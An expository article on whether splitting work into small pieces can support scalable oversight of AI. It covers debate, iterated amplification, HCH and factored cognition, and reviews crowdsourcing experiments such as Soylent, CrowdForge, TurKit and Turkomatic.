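# What Crowdsourced Task Decomposition Experiments Reveal About Supervising AI by Splitting Up the Work

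## Splitting up thinking work, and why AI oversight might depend on it

Task decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks and later combining the results. Most large organisations, such as electric car makers, depend on it. Since the late 2010s, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have hoped that decomposition could also let people supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for any one person to assess.

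Suppose a judge must decide whether a mathematical proof is sound, but the proof runs to thousands of pages and belongs to a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how two AI systems might help. One, Alice, claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing the disagreement until a single inference remains, and the judge rules on that.

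The inference may still contain words the judge doesn't know. Suppose both sides accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows no category theory can still see that the free functor must then be unique, so if Alice denies it, she loses. She can't switch to a mistake on another page, because she has already committed to where the *first* mistake is.

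The judge never reads the proof, and the verdict on thousands of pages depends on one small step. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy. People may be bad at checking statements full of words they don't understand, and one of the systems might insert a step that only looks logical.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of finding ways to judge AI work that the overseer could not judge unaided. The problem gets harder as the systems improve. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people must evaluate longer and more complex outputs with every new generation of models. An AI agent may also act faster than anyone can review, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Software can do some of the checking, for instance by running a program's tests. But many tasks have subjective or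 fuzzy descriptions, and a person still has to verify the output of those tasks, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

A person with an hour to spare cannot absorb a year's worth of work, but many people, or one person with many AI helpers, might cover it together if it could be split into pieces that each fit into an hour. Several of the best-known oversight proposals rely on splitting up work this way, though not all do; in Constitutional AI, for example, a model gives feedback according to written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling (in which people train models to help them evaluate other models) as ways to break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes debate as a way to reduce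 a difficult question to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve. If hard questions cannot be broken down like this, these proposals lose most of their appeal.

### Three proposals and what they assume

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who has the help of many copies of the current model, then repeats the process with the improved model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method for question-answering. A person, H, receives a question and writes a subquestion, which a copy of the model, X, answers. H repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, then answers the original question. X learns to predict the answers this team gives, and nobody supplies correct answers from outside. At first X produces nonsense, so H answers easy questions alone and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can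 handle easy questions, H can split slightly harder ones into easy pieces, and X learns to copy the answers to the harder questions too.

Their example is a choice between two designs for a transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost divides again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The split need not be efficient. X can still learn from ten copies that together do only ten per cent better than one, and the copies can work one after another if the task does not allow them to work at once. But H has to find useful subquestions without taking in the whole task, which is demanding. H would look at only small parts of a hundred-page design document, and Christiano and colleagues hoped that the questions would shrink until each depended on an isolated fact. They thought this likely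 for real tasks but left a convincing demonstration to later work.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal that iterated amplification would approach with unlimited computing power. Christiano imagined a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. The result is a tree of people, each answering a question by putting subquestions to others in the same position. The tree is useful only if the questions get smaller further down. If every Hugh passes his question along unchanged, the tree goes on forever and nobody does any work. But a Hugh asked to prove a conjecture could request three lemmas that would settle it, and the Hughs who receive those could either prove them or request smaller ones. Researchers dispute how closely the people in such a tree would resemble hired strangers on a crowdsourcing site, but either way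 HCH depends on people being able to answer a question or split it well while seeing little beyond it.

In debate, two models give competing answers and take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks one winner. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with counting. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers are below a million. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings, one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The full justification is a tree with a million leaves, but the debate follows only one path through it.

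Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no errors, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who inspects an answer without a debate can settle only problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check. The researchers offered this result as an analogy, since human judges make errors.

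In debate, the judge doesn't have to think up subquestions, because the opponent chooses where to look. But debate assumes that the judge will decide the last small disagreement correctly, and that this decision settles the question above it. In the primes example, addition guarantees the second assumption. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it holds when the judge must weigh several lines of evidence together.

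### Paid crowd work

Companies and researchers were splitting up work among strangers on the internet well before anyone proposed doing so to oversee AI. The best-known marketplace for this is Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Fast Forward Labs' *Crowdwork for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that it is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Market researchers use the site to run surveys, and data scientists use it to get labelled examples for training AI.

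*The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) defines crowd work as paid online tasks that scattered workers do for "requesters", the people or firms that post them. Most jobs on Mechanical Turk are microtasks, pieces of work meant to take a stranger seconds or minutes. A macrotask is a whole job given to one worker. Workers earn a fee per piece, and the paper cites reports that they averaged about two dollars an hour.

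Microtasks are usually done by short-tenure workers, who spend only minutes on a task and have no memory of it before or after. Such workers have little context, meaning knowledge of the larger task beyond the subtask's own text. The requester can supply more, but then the worker has to read it. The context cost is the time a worker spends absorbing earlier or related work before adding anything, and it can take up most of the time on a short job. For example, four minutes of reading leaves one minute of a five-minute task.

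Requesters have two main tools for getting good work out of this arrangement. One is redundancy, which means giving the same subtask to several workers and choosing among their results or averaging them. Requesters need such a check because 30 per cent or more of submissions on Mechanical Turk may be of low quality, according to estimates collected by Kittur and colleagues. Redundancy works best for tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as labelling, where workers can vote. It is harder to use for essays, because each worker will write a different one.

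The other tool is the workflow, a fixed plan that sets the subtasks, their order, and how to combine the results. For instance, someone has to settle the outline of an article before others can write its sections. Workflows run into trouble when subtasks are interdependent, meaning that doing one well requires knowing the others. Labeling a thousand photographs involves almost no interdependence, but writing the sections of an article involves much more, because one section may repeat or contradict another. Kittur and colleagues judged the crowd workflows of 2013 to be brittle and most successful on narrowly targeted tasks. They also warned that no single person may be able to specify every subtask in advance, since the subtasks can change as the work goes on.

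### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

The research organisation Ought set out to study such splitting with AI alignment in mind. It calls the idea factored cognition, which means solving a thinking task through small, self-contained subtasks, each done by someone with minimal context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question and can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. Every copy is then given a hundred assistants of its own. The two layers together hold 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours of thought, though nobody in them thinks for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought asks what such an arrangement could do if the layers continued, and what it still couldn't do.

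The Factored Cognition Hypothesis holds that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by recursively dividing them into self-contained, interpretable subtasks, each of which a person can solve in ten minutes. A cognitive task is one whose goal is to provide information or answer a question, such as analysing a dataset or summarising a story. "Recursively" means that any subtask that is still too big is divided again, and "interpretable" means that a person can read the subtask and understand what to do. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), a report on programmers who handed on unfinished work every ten minutes, gives a looser version that drops the time limit and requires only that the subtasks be easier than the original task.

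The time limit has to do with training. To teach a model to think as people do, Ought needs recordings of people thinking in small, explicit steps. A reader commenting on Goldhaber and Evans's post pointed out that researchers can collect many samples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years.

The hypothesis's most demanding requirement is that each subtask be self-contained, meaning that someone who does not know the overall task can solve it. If the task is a hard physics problem, a person who has never seen the problem and does not know that physics is involved must be able to do the piece. Ordinary teamwork does not require this, since an engineer who designs a car's brakes knows that they are for a car. In the transit example, "What did these five tram lines cost per kilometre?" is self-contained if the five lines are supplied with it. "Is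 the second design's budget realistic?" is not, because the reader would have to find the design, the budget and some idea of what counts as realistic. Whoever writes a subtask therefore has to anticipate what a stranger will lack. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* includes a less strict arrangement, in which a person can go back to an earlier helper with a follow-up question and so need not include everything in the first message.

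Factored cognition looks a lot like crowdsourcing, though Goldhaber and Evans call the similarity superficial for two reasons. In crowdsourcing, someone has usually decided beforehand how to divide the task, whereas participants in factored cognition must work out how to divide a task that nobody has divided before. And contributors to volunteer projects such as Wikipedia can build up expertise for years, while a participant in factored cognition has only minutes. This second difference applies much less to Mechanical Turk, where the workers are also strangers who stay only briefly. Paid microtask work is therefore more like factored cognition than volunteer projects are, and more useful as evidence.

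### Producing an answer and judging one

Ought's experiments and the oversight proposals use decomposition either to produce an answer, which is called factored generation, or to judge an answer that someone else produced, which is called factored evaluation. The Hughs of HCH are doing factored generation when they build a proof out of lemmas. Iterated amplification can be used for either, because the assisted person could score the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy.

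The difficulty in generating an answer is that someone has to split the task before anyone knows the solution. In evaluation, the answer already exists, and an expert who knows the material can lay out the case for it piece by piece. The judges then do not have to work out how to split the task, but they depend on the expert who did.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) structured such a case as a claim tree, in which subclaims support a main claim and quotations support the subclaims. The main claim might be that, according to a review, a film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. An expert who has read the whole review writes the subclaims and picks the quotations, and a second expert adds quotations that count against the subclaims. One judge then sees a single subclaim with its quotations and estimates how likely it is to be true. Another sees the main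 claim and estimates how likely it is to be true, assuming all the subclaims are. No judge reads the review or sees the rest of the tree. In a debate, by contrast, a judge usually reads the entire exchange before naming a winner.

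## Workflows designed in advance

In a claim tree, an expert divides up the argument before any judge sees a piece of it. Several well-known crowdsourcing experiments of the early 2010s also divided the work in advance. Researchers chose the kinds of subtask, wrote instructions for each, and then hired strangers to do them. The results show how much workers who stay only briefly can achieve when someone else has already worked out how to split the task.

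### Soylent: three stages for one edit

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) connected Microsoft Word to Mechanical Turk so that a writer could select a passage and have workers there shorten or proofread it. After dozens of experiments, the researchers' rule of thumb was that about 30 per cent of the results were poor when a task was open-ended, such as showing a worker a paragraph and asking for a better one.

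Some workers did as little as they could. One proofread a school essay full of mistakes and changed a single character. Others did too much. A worker who had to reword one phrase replaced the adjective "dominant" with a string of ten alternatives, which wrecked the sentence. Some added new mistakes, such as cutting the title of *Of Mice and Men* to *Of Mice* or calling the novel a film.

The researchers' answer was a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, it first has up to ten workers mark phrases that could be shorter (Find). The software keeps any passage that at least a fifth of them marked. Three to five workers then rewrite each passage (Fix). They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the part around the passage, and they also vote on whether to delete the passage. Finally, three to five workers who did not work on the rewrites flag any that are badly written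 or change the meaning (Verify). The software removes the rewrites that a majority flagged and combines the rest to reach the length the writer wants.

Each division stops a particular kind of error. A lazy worker who could choose what to fix would always choose the easiest problem and leave the harder ones. Separating Find from Fix prevents this because the software assigns the passage. The limit on what workers can edit also keeps an overeager one from rewriting the whole paragraph, and Verify is meant to catch new mistakes. The split also makes it possible to vote on fixes, because if five people each edited a whole paragraph, the software could not match up the rival solutions to the same problem.

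Bernstein and colleagues tried the shortening tool on five texts, ranging from a blog post to dense technical writing. One pass cut them to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. The median shortening took just under two minutes of work, plus about 18 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks.

The voting helped less than one might expect. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 (29 per cent) were ungrammatical. Verify removed 19 of those, but it also removed 15 grammatical ones. Of the 92 left, 18 (about 20 per cent) were ungrammatical.

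Proofreading went better, although the raw suggestions were worse. The researchers counted 49 errors in another five texts. Workers found 33 of them and the workflow fixed 29, while Word's checker found 15. Of the 62 corrections that workers proposed, 28 were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that workers are much better at checking than at writing. Voters also had different tasks in the two tools, which may explain part of the gap. The proofreading tool needed only the best correction for each passage, so voters just had to spot one good option among several bad ones. The shortening tool kept every rewrite that voters didn't reject, so any bad one they missed stayed in.

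Some of the remaining errors arose because workers edited related parts of the text separately. One technical sentence described two parts of a computer key, each with a description followed by a name in brackets. Two workers shortened one half each. One cut the bracketed name and the other cut the description, so the halves no longer matched. Either cut could have been fine alone, and neither worker could have predicted what the other would do. Missing context also caused problems. Some proofreaders did not know what a GUI (a graphical user interface) was, so they could not tell that the writer meant the plural.

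### CrowdForge: an encyclopedia article in 36 pieces

Bernstein and colleagues did not compare their workflow with single workers who edited whole paragraphs. In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran that kind of comparison on a larger task, writing an encyclopedia article. Their system, CrowdForge, borrowed its structure from MapReduce, a method for spreading data processing across many computers. In a partition task, a worker divides the job into parts. Workers then process each part separately in map tasks and merge the results in reduce tasks.

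For an article about New York City, the partition worker wrote an outline of headings such as "History" and "Geography". For each heading, several map workers each submitted one fact and a link to its source. A reduce worker then turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph, and the software placed the paragraphs one after another. The researchers separated the research from the writing because they judged that doing both for a section was too much for one microtask.

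The researchers produced five articles this way. On average, each took 36 subtasks, cost $3.26 and ran to 658 words. They also paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone, and those articles averaged 393 words. Fifteen other workers then rated each article out of five for its use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure, and how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = .05). The group articles also varied less in quality. The entry on New York in the Simple English Wikipedia, which uses basic vocabulary, scored 3.95.

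This is decent evidence that dozens of strangers can match one stranger on the same budget, and perhaps do a little better. But it covers only thirteen articles about one city, and the raters were crowd workers too. The topic also suits the method. Joining the paragraphs can work because a section on getting around New York doesn't depend much on the section about its history. An article that had to build an argument from one section to the next would be a harder test.

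One of the five group articles suffered because every later step built on a bad outline written by a single worker. The researchers tested a remedy in a separate experiment. Twenty workers each outlined an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and twenty others each combined the best elements of three of those outlines into a new one. When new workers compared original outlines with merged ones, they chose the merged outline 61 per cent of the time. Merging also got rid of the worst outlines. Seven of the originals won no more than 35 per cent of their comparisons, while every merged outline won more than that.

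Sometimes a task got done only when it was split up. The researchers wanted a table comparing cars for a suburban family. One worker listed criteria such as safety, another listed cars, and others filled in the cells. The table took 54 subtasks and cost $3.70. No worker would produce such a table alone, even for more money than the whole group had earned.

The most ambitious test was turning a paper from the journal *Science*, about how social influence makes songs popular, into a news story. Two professional journalists helped the researchers work out the parts of such a story, and the final workflow had 31 subtasks and cost about $100. The researchers first asked workers to read the whole paper and give its most important point, but this was too much reading. Workers did better when they were given only the abstract, with another paper's abstract and the opening of a news story about that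 paper as an example. Seven of the first ten workers then mentioned the role of social influence in their opening lines.

Four expert raters scored these openings between 1.25 and 6.25 out of seven. Descriptions of what the scientists had done, which required workers to read about a whole experiment, scored only between 1.8 and 4.4. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned another important finding, that it was hard to predict which songs would become popular. The *Science* paper's lead author, who was one of the raters, said many real reporters had missed it too.

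### TurKit: building on earlier work or starting afresh

In CrowdForge, several workers could gather facts under the same heading without seeing what the others had found. A designer can instead have workers take turns, each improving the previous worker's result. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) presented a toolkit for writing programs that hire people to work this way. For example, one worker describes a photograph and the next tries to improve the description. Others vote on which version is better, and the winning version goes to the next worker. A description of a lightning photograph began as "Lightening strike in a blue sky near a tree and a building". Over six rounds it grew into a short paragraph about the silhouetted trees, the dark sky and the many arms of the lightning. Along the way, voters rejected a version that called the picture a "wonderful capture of the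 nature".

Also in 2010, *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues) tested whether workers write better descriptions by taking turns than by working separately. For each of thirty photographs, six workers improved a description in turn, while six others each wrote one from scratch. Votes picked the best description from each group, and other workers rated the winners out of ten. Descriptions written in turns averaged 7.9, and those written separately averaged 7.4. But the ones written in turns were also longer, at 336 characters against 241, and the extra length was enough to explain their higher ratings. CrowdForge's group articles were also much longer than the individual ones, so length may have helped them too.

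Taking turns had a drawback when the task called for variety. Little and colleagues asked workers to name six invented companies. Workers who could see earlier suggestions came up with names that were rated slightly higher on average (6.4 against 6.2), but for four of the six companies, the best name came from someone working alone. Seeing earlier ideas seems to have narrowed people's thinking. The first worker to name an online chat company used "chat" in all five suggestions, and the next two workers did the same.

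Early mistakes could also mislead later workers. In a third experiment, sixteen workers tried to read a badly blurred passage, either alone or with the previous worker's guesses filled in. Across twelve passages the two methods did about equally well, with 65 per cent of words right when workers took turns and 62 per cent when they worked separately. But one passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", and the first workers to take turns on it read it as an offer of help. Their guesses seemed plausible, so later workers kept them, and after sixteen turns only 30 per cent of the words were right. Several people who worked on the same passage alone read it almost perfectly.

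Little and colleagues suggested starting several separate chains and continuing only the best one. That would give later workers something to build on without tying the result to one person's first guess.

### One person, whole task or pieces

All of these experiments changed two things at once, by splitting the work into small pieces and by giving the pieces to different people. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues separated the two in *Break It Down* (2015) by having the same person do all the pieces. They recruited 110 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing company, paid them three dollars each, and assigned each person to arithmetic, sorting or transcription. Each person did their type of task whole and in pieces, both with and without interruptions, with the four conditions in random order.

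| | Arithmetic | Sorting | Transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42 | 28 | 40 |
| Whole task | Add up ten prices on a receipt | Order seven lines by how many odd numbers each contains | Type out about 30 seconds of an audiobook |
| In pieces | Add one price at a time to a running total | Compare two lines at a time | Type out five short clips |
| Time for the whole task, without interruptions | 55 seconds | 85 seconds | 189 seconds |
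| Errors on the whole task, without interruptions | 10% of totals wrong | Distance of 0.33 from the correct order (0 is perfect) | 14% of words wrong |
| Effect of splitting on time | Longer | Longer | No significant change |
| Effect of splitting on errors | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Reduction in reported workload | 6.2% | 9.2% | 5.7% |

The times and error rates in the table come from Cheng and colleagues' statistical model. For arithmetic, the estimated error rate was about 5 per cent when the task came in pieces, half the rate for the whole task. The split version took longer, by about 42 seconds according to the paper's text and 19 according to the model. Either is a large increase on a task that takes less than a minute. Even so, 77 per cent of participants preferred working in pieces.

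People probably made fewer mistakes when the task was split because they recorded some of their thinking on the screen. In the arithmetic task, for example, they typed in the running total instead of holding it in their heads. The software also made them use a careful method, whereas people given the whole task could choose a faster and sloppier one. Transcription took about the same time either way, perhaps because people given the whole task were already splitting it up themselves by stopping and starting the recording.

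The evidence on interruptions is weaker. During an interrupted task, participants had to stop eight times to solve a sum that appeared on the screen. Interruptions slowed people down on the arithmetic task when it was left whole. Across all three types of task, splitting seemed to protect against such delays, but the result fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Interruptions had no clear effect on the number of errors.

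Splitting a task can therefore improve the work even without adding people. But the participants in this experiment never had to continue a stranger's work, and they knew what the whole task was. The tasks were also short, and each had an obvious way to divide it. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that many complex tasks have no such structure.

### The work that happens before the workers arrive

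In the successful workflows, the designers knew the structure of the finished product before anyone started. A receipt total is a sum, an article about a city has familiar headings, and the journalists could tell the CrowdForge researchers what goes into a news story. Workers could also check most pieces without seeing the rest. Someone can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical, or that a source supports a fact, without reading the whole article.

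These workflows did less well when quality depended on how distant parts fitted together. *Technical Perspective*, a 2015 commentary on Soylent, warned of quality problems when an edit covers a large area or several separate but related ones. Bernstein's doctoral thesis, *Crowd-Powered Systems* (2012), made a similar point about his own system. Workers may together have read every word of a document, yet none may know enough about the whole to say that a section should be cut.

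Bernstein also warned about tasks that require a lot of context. Rating a Wikipedia article takes seconds, but only after several minutes of reading, and workers often skipped the reading. The designer's job is largely to reduce the context workers need. CrowdForge's researchers did this by replacing the *Science* paper with its abstract, which they could do only because the scientists had already written a good summary.

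Getting the workflow to work also took labour that hardly shows in the results. Little's thesis, *Programming with Human Computation* (2011), describes this labour in unusual detail. Little built a workflow for copying handwritten medical forms into a spreadsheet. To protect patients' privacy, each worker would see only a small part of a completed form. Workers first drew boxes on a blank form to show where the writing would go. Others then labelled the boxes, and a third group typed out what patients had written in them.

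Little tested each phase on made-up forms that he had paid workers to print, fill in and scan. He added an instruction about tick marks after early workers did not know what to type for them. Before the final test on thirty real forms, he removed names and phone numbers, lined up the scans by hand, and cut out parts his system could not handle, including a list that would not fit into a spreadsheet cell. Workers then found 61 of the 64 fields he wanted. They missed the other three because they had drawn boxes of very different widths, which Little had not anticipated and his software could not match up.

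TurKit made this kind of trial and error cheap by storing every worker's answer, so a programmer could change the later steps and run the program again without paying for the earlier ones twice. Little and colleagues suggested writing the first part of a workflow and looking at the results before deciding what the rest should do. Besides dividing up the task, someone who works like this sees the whole result, notices what went wrong and changes the plan, while each worker sees only one step. Even in CrowdForge, where workers chose an article's headings, the researchers had decided that there would be headings, then facts, then paragraphs. A system called Turkomatic let workers make more of that decision.

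### What this means for oversight

In iterated amplification and HCH, the person who receives a question has to design the workflow on the spot. Each Hugh can ask further questions, but he can't spend months running pilots as Soylent's designers did. A mistake near the top of the tree could do a lot of damage. CrowdForge divided each article only once, and a bad outline still spoiled one of the five. A tree with many levels has many more places where this could happen. Having several people propose a split and then merging their proposals might help, as it did with the oil spill outlines, but it would multiply the work.

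The designed workflows are therefore weak evidence for schemes in which people must decide how to split the work as they go, but better evidence for overseeing repetitive work. For instance, a company that reviews thousands of similar pieces of AI-written code could have an expert design and test the review process once, then reuse it. Debate also leaves the judge less to improvise, and researchers can test and revise its rules in advance.

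However, testing a workflow requires a way to judge the finished product. Little could compare the workers' transcriptions with the forms, and Bernstein and colleagues could count the grammatical errors themselves, so they knew when a workflow had failed. In scalable oversight, nobody can judge the product unaided. An overseer could test a workflow on easier problems with known answers and then use it on harder ones, but the harder problems might need to be divided differently, and the overseer might not notice if the workflow stopped working.

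## Letting the workers split the task themselves

In HCH, a person who receives a question must decide whether to answer it or break it into smaller ones. Turkomatic put workers on Mechanical Turk in nearly the same position, which makes it the crowd experiment closest in form to HCH. *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic* (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012) describes a system that takes a job in ordinary language from a requester and has workers plan it, do it and combine the results. Unlike CrowdForge's workers, Turkomatic's workers had no template to follow.

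### Price, divide, solve

The procedure, price-divide-solve, treats every task the same way, whether it came from the requester or from another worker:

1. *Price.* A worker reads the task and decides whether it is simple enough to do for the money on offer.
2. *Solve.* If it is, workers submit solutions and other workers vote for the best one.
3. *Divide.* If it isn't, workers submit lists of simpler subtasks and other workers vote for the best list. Each subtask on the winning list goes back to the first step.
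4. *Merge.* When every subtask on a list has a solution, a worker combines them into a solution for the task they came from.

The jobs paid $0.05 or $0.20 and had a 20-minute limit.

Suppose a requester wants a beginner's guide to beekeeping. A worker decides that this is too much for twenty cents, and the winning list of subtasks has one on equipment and another on the beekeeping year. One worker writes the equipment section straight away, while another finds the year too big and splits it into four seasons. Once the four seasons are written, a worker merges them into an account of the year, and another merges that with the equipment section. The software has no features specific to beekeeping or to guides.

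The procedure is recursive and stops only when workers choose to solve a task instead of dividing it. When a computer sorts a list by cutting it in half, each half is shorter than the list, but tasks written in English have no such measure of size. Strangers who would leave within minutes had to judge whether a subtask was really easier than its parent.

The people in HCH have some advantages over these workers. Hugh can use the answer to one subquestion to choose the next, whereas a Turkomatic worker wrote the whole list at once and had usually left by the time anyone acted on it. Hugh also knows who will receive his subquestions, because they all go to people just like him.

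### What unsupervised crowds produced

Kulkarni and colleagues tried about twenty kinds of request, and crowds working without supervision completed only some of them.

The workers split the writing of one essay into seven subtasks, solved them and merged the results into a usable text. An essay is an easy test, though, because most people learn at school that it has an introduction, a few paragraphs and a conclusion. The workers may therefore have shared a workflow before they started, even if no researcher gave them one.

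Workers split another essay into seventeen subtasks, and the job then stalled because of starvation, which occurs when nobody is willing to do a subtask. The merge above that subtask can't begin, nor can the merges above that, so one unpopular subtask can hold up the entire job. Low pay probably contributed. A worker who used all 20 minutes on a twenty-cent job would earn sixty cents an hour, less than a third of the reported average on the site. Splitting can make the deal worse for workers, because a small piece of a large plan may take longer to understand than to do.

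A request to plan a road trip grew to 55 subtasks and went wrong. Workers were asked at least three times, in different parts of the plan, for the landmarks along the route.

The oddest result came when a requester asked about department chairs, meaning the heads of university departments, and the crowd returned chairs from IKEA. A worker could make this mistake after seeing only a few words about chairs, without knowing what the requester wanted.

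### How the splits went wrong

Some workers divided tasks at the wrong scale. One subtask for an essay was to "acquire a writing utensil", which is a real step in writing by hand but useless as a job for another online worker.

Judging the right scale is hard even when workers try to be helpful. In *Crowdsourcing General Computation*, Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues (2011) asked workers on the same site to suggest one step each towards helping a loved one with Lou Gehrig's disease, a fatal disease of the nerves. One suggested reading a particular book, which anyone could do at once. Another suggested researching the disease, which is a project in itself. Zhang and colleagues proposed asking workers, for each step, whether someone could act on it as written or had to divide it further. Turkomatic's price step is much the same check, but it comes after someone has written the subtask. It can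 catch a subtask that is too large, but not one that is too small to be worth having.

Other splits would have worked only if one person had carried out every step. For example, a worker might divide an essay into "decide what you think about the topic" and "write down your reasons". This is sensible for a single writer, but when two strangers take one step each, the second has to justify the first's opinion, perhaps after reading only a sentence about it. People plan a task by thinking of how they would do it themselves, and such plans rely on remembering the earlier steps. Turkomatic's workers had to plan for a group with no shared memory, which is a less familiar skill.

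The road trip task suffered from cycling, in which repeated splitting produces the original task again a few levels down. After several splits, workers lost track of what their piece was for. A worker who receives "find places to stop" without a clear sense of the rest may treat it as a request to plan a trip, and divide it into choosing a route, listing the landmarks and so on.

Similar failures can occur on much simpler problems. Zhang and colleagues had workers solve a sliding-tile puzzle in which each person could make only one move. With so little context, successive workers could get stuck on a difficult position and keep returning the board to earlier arrangements. In one version, each worker also saw the previous move and a short explanation of it. This helped in some cases, such as when a worker spotted a sequence of moves that led forward and described it to the next person.

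A trip is also hard to divide. An extra hour at one stop means an hour less for the others, and the order of the stops determines the amount of driving. Zhang, Law and colleagues argued in *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints* (2012) that such tasks don't suit divide-and-conquer, and had workers plan trips without splitting them. Everyone saw and edited one shared itinerary. The software calculated travel times and posted a to-do item whenever the plan broke one of the requester's numerical rules, for example by having no lunch or running past nine in the evening.

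Workers earned 15 cents for each contribution, however small. They planned day trips in eight American cities, and when the to-do items were displayed, all eight itineraries met the numerical rules. The New York plan took 64 contributions from 17 people and cost $9.60. The comparison with Turkomatic's road trip is loose because these plans covered only one day. But the workers were similar and earned similar pay, which suggests that the trouble with the road trip came largely from splitting the task.

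### Putting the pieces back together

Merging gets less attention than splitting, but it limits how large a task the method can handle. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) pointed out that when a single worker combines the results, as in Turkomatic and CrowdForge, the job can't be larger than what that worker can read. They instead had workers summarise a few pieces at a time, then had others summarise the summaries. This suits a question with a short answer, since each person reads only a little, but it works less well for an itinerary or an essay, because the requester wants the whole text and somebody has to check that it is coherent.

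Merging can fail even when the text is short and there is no time pressure. *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a class assignment in which a student rebuilt price-divide-solve using text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, for every job. Classmates rated the copy as faithful, and on most test cases the student judged its writing better than the model's response to a single prompt. Yet when subtasks gave conflicting answers, the merge step kept them all, so one text gave a university's mascot as both a Scot and an owl.

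The assignment required only three test cases, so the student's verdict on quality is weak evidence. The mascot is still informative. A model doesn't refuse a job because of the pay, and the text was short enough to read in full. The pieces were inconsistent because separate calls had produced them independently, and the merge prompt didn't require the model to choose between them. Wu and colleagues thought people would be more likely to drop redundant or misplaced pieces.

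### Why voting did not help

Turkomatic already had several workers propose ways to divide a task and others vote for the best. This redundancy should have removed the foolish proposals, but Kulkarni and colleagues found that voters preferred more detailed splits. Each extra subtask was another that a worker could misread, do badly or never pick up.

If each subtask had a 95 per cent chance of going right and the job needed all of them, a plan with seven subtasks would succeed about 70 per cent of the time, one with 17 about 42 per cent, and one with 55 about 6 per cent. Real plans can be less fragile than this, because some subtasks hardly matter and a good merger can repair others, or more fragile, because a misunderstanding near the top affects everything below it.

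The voters' preference for long lists is understandable, because a long list looks thorough and they have nothing else to go on when they vote. Soylent's voters could see that a rewritten sentence was ungrammatical by reading it, but to see that two subtasks on a list will overlap, voters have to imagine strangers carrying them out. Voting can cancel out mistakes that differ from one worker to the next, but it reinforces this preference because most workers share it.

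The same difficulty comes up when researchers train AI agents to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained language models that can launch copies of themselves to work on subtasks, and those copies can launch more. Each copy is rewarded for succeeding at its own task, with a bonus for delegating well. The bonus is the share of its subtasks that succeeded, multiplied by a weight the researchers set (0.4 in an experiment on long documents, and zero in a crafting game where the model already delegated enough). Because the bonus depends on the share of subtasks that succeed, not the number, an agent gains nothing by creating more subtasks just to collect it, and a similar correction might also have helped Turkomatic's voters.

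A split can be bad, however, even when most of its subtasks succeed. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) argues that rewarding solved subtasks does not test whether they were the right ones to create. A subtask like "Acquire a writing utensil" would probably succeed every time. The paper's method credits a delegation only if the whole task is solved, and in proportion to how much of the bottom-level work the delegation covered, so trivial delegations earn almost nothing. The extra reward helped when subtasks depended on each other and made little difference when they were nearly independent, which fits Turkomatic's results with essays and trips. But the method requires some way to tell whether the whole task was solved, and an overseer may not have one.

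### With the requester watching

In a second study, Kulkarni and colleagues let the requester watch the plan develop and step in by editing subtasks and solutions or asking the crowd for new ones. The researchers also compared ordinary workers with a group of five experts.

The experts needed no interventions from the requester on two tasks and one intervention on a third. With ordinary crowds, the requester intervened three times on one task and four times on another, and ended one run early. Supervision improved the results substantially with only a handful of corrections.

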